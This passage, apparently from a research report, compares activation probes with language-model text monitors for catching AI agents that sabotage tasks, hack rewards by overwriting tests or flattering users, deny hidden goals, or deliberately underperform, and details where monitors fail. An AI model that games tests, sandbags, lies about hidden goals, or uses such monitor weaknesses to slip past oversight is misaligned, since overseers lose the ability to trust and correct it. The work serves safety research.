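| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | no usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

A tiny difference in AUC can hide a gap this large because AUC covers every possible threshold. If $R(f)$ is the recall at false-positive rate $f$, then

$$AUC = \int_0^1 R(f)\,df$$

The part of this area between $f = 0$ and $f = 0.01$ is at most 0.01. If one monitor's recall were 30 percentage points higher throughout that range, its AUC would rise by only 0.003. Yet this range matters most when sabotage is rare.

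False alarms also add up over a long run. Honest BashArena runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 78 steps, so a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per step would flag more than half of them at least once if its errors were independent.

### Choices that affect the probes' lead

Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same test steps they used to measure recall. Every monitor had this advantage, and there were thousands of honest steps, so this choice probably didn't distort the comparison much. But the same threshold might produce far more or far fewer alarms on new work.

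The fixed 1% limit also penalizes monitors that give many steps the same score. On SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score of 100 to so many of Qwen3.5-397B's honest steps that no threshold met the limit, and its recall counted as zero. At a false-positive rate of 1.1%, its recall was 60%, much closer to the EFC probe's 73%.

The choice of question also helped the probes. On BashArena they used a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because the general one caused too many false alarms. With Qwen3.5-397B, the specific question raised the AUC of every type of probe by three to six percentage points. With the general question, the EFC probe would probably have scored about 95% or less, below Claude Haiku's 97.6%. The text monitors used the same prompts in both collections.

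The labels may also have favored the probes. Once an agent took its first step toward the side task, every later step was labeled bad, even if it was harmless. This labeling suits a monitor that judges everything the agent has done so far. A text monitor that focused on the latest action could lose recall by correctly judging that action safe.

Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5, one of the text monitors, from assessing about half of Qwen3.5-397B's sabotage steps on SHADE-Arena and about 5% of the other steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues treated each block as a maximum suspicion score. This was reasonable, but the test doesn't show how well the model would have judged the blocked steps.

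More fundamentally, the agents sabotaged their work because they were instructed to. If those instructions were still in an agent's context when the probes read its hidden states, those states could have reflected an explicit order that the text monitors weren't given. A model that sabotages on its own initiative would have no such order in its context. The text monitors might also have done better with access to the agents' written reasoning, so the results don't show that probes beat every output-based monitor.

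### Mixed results for probes

Even in this study, a text monitor sometimes outperformed the probes. When Kimi K3 was the agent on SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the best probe's 64.5%. At a 5% false-positive rate, the figures were 92.0% and 89.2%.

No single type of probe was best everywhere. With Nemotron-3 Ultra on SHADE-Arena, the simple linear probes caught 46% of the bad steps at the 1% limit, but EFC caught only 29%. A team that chose EFC because of its results on the other two large agents would have caught fewer bad steps here than with the linear probes. Comparing the best of four probes with each text monitor therefore makes probes look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

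Probes also needed a capable model to work well. On Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest agent, the best probe caught only 14% of bad steps at the same limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite two earlier negative results. In one, methods that use internal states gave no measurable help to an AI agent that looks for hidden problems in models. In the other, probes failed to detect models lying about a hidden goal. The new probes did much better on those models, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to the probes or their training data.

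Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared probes with language-model judges in a different role, using their verdicts to discourage cheating during training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three settings where it could earn reward by overwriting the tests for its code, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or filling a biography with invented facts.

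In the coding setting, simple penalties from either kind of monitor failed to stop most runs from cheating. The experiments in the other two settings used an improved design with lower alarm thresholds and easier tasks. The improved judge was a stronger model, and the improved probe removed suspicious answers from training instead of penalizing them. The table shows the change in the cheating rate, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

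| Setting | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −22 | −23 |
| Biographies | −9 | −86 |

The probe did badly on biographies partly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared as the model learned, compared with 68% of the bad examples in its own training data. Both internal and output-based monitors can degrade when developers train a model against them.

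The result favors judges, but the comparison was unequal. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probes on data from outside the test settings, while the judges received a description of the task and were much larger than the model they judged. The experiments also covered only one small model.

### Access, cost and retraining

Internal-signal monitors need access to the model's computation. Developers have that access to their own models, as does anyone who runs an open model. A company that rents a coding agent over the internet usually doesn't, so it would have to rely on the provider to run the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored only agents that were open models. The Claude and GPT models in the study worked only from text, as monitors or as judges that labelled the agents' steps and checked the labels.

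Output-based monitors need only a record of the agent's work, so they are the practical choice for most customers and outside auditors. However, a provider's safety filter can interfere, as it did with Claude Opus.

The time a probe saves depends on what it replaces. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the coding model took about 25 milliseconds to generate one token, so a full 600-token turn would take about 15 seconds. The main probe added 3 milliseconds. Having the same model reread the files and give a verdict added 36 milliseconds, more than ten times as much but only about 0.2% of the time spent writing. The file features took less computation than either and ran on an ordinary processor.

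Costs grow when the monitor is a large model and the agent's work is long. A text monitor that checks each of 78 steps and rereads the whole history every time has to read the equivalent of

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 78 = \frac{78 \times 79}{2} = 3{,}081$$

steps, unless it can reuse its earlier computation. To limit costs on BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the separate text monitors score only every fourth step and the last one. They describe the probes as orders of magnitude cheaper than the text monitors. Their probes aren't free, though, because the agent's model still has to process the extra question and both answers after every step.

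A probe also has to be retrained for each new model. A team could reuse the FIBS labels but would have to run the conversations through the new model. When Jiang and colleagues moved to a larger Qwen model, they collected and labelled 8,960 new runs. A text monitor can be used on the day a new coding model arrives, though its threshold may need adjusting.

### Explaining an alarm to a reviewer

Google's experience suggests that developers dismiss warnings whose reasons they can't see. A probe produces only a number, while a language model can write an explanation and a file feature can point to something definite, such as a deleted test.

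Some probes can at least show a reviewer where to start. The top-eight probe could highlight the tokens with the highest scores, and the FIBS probes score each action separately. In one example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, the score crossed the threshold at the first step of the side task. But a high score on a line of code doesn't show what is wrong with it.

A language model's explanation can be mistaken, and a confident mistake could mislead a reviewer more than a bare number would. It would be sensible to use a probe that takes little compute to select suspicious steps, then a language model to examine them before a person is involved. OpenAI's system of small classifiers followed by automated investigators works roughly this way. The language model should have the option of returning a finding of no problem, because a model instructed to justify every alarm might produce a false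 justification.

### Dependence on what the model represents

Sometimes the text alone doesn't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who asked about renting processors, and to deny doing so. The model had no such goal with free users, so a denial with the same wording could be a lie to a business customer and true to a free user. A probe separated the false denials from honest answers with an AUC of 99.7%, and it flagged only 2% of the true denials.

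A text monitor given only the denial couldn't make this distinction. One that also read the model's recommendations might catch the model, since it suggested Bird Labs in nearly every answer to a business customer about processors. Text monitors have more evidence when a hidden goal affects visible behavior.

The probes were less reliable on some of the other seven models with hidden goals. One of these models had learned to answer math questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and to deny underperforming. The probes' AUC on its denials was only 63%. It rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behavior, which suggests that without the example the model may not have represented its denial as false, leaving the probes little to detect.

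Across all eight models, the trained probe did no better than a much simpler internal signal, the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had been truthful. The median AUC was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the probabilities.

A lie detector may also miss honest coding mistakes. If an agent misread a pricing rule and was later asked whether it had taken any unauthorized actions, its answer of "No" would not be a lie. A reviewer or text monitor could still find the mistake by comparing the code with the pricing rules.
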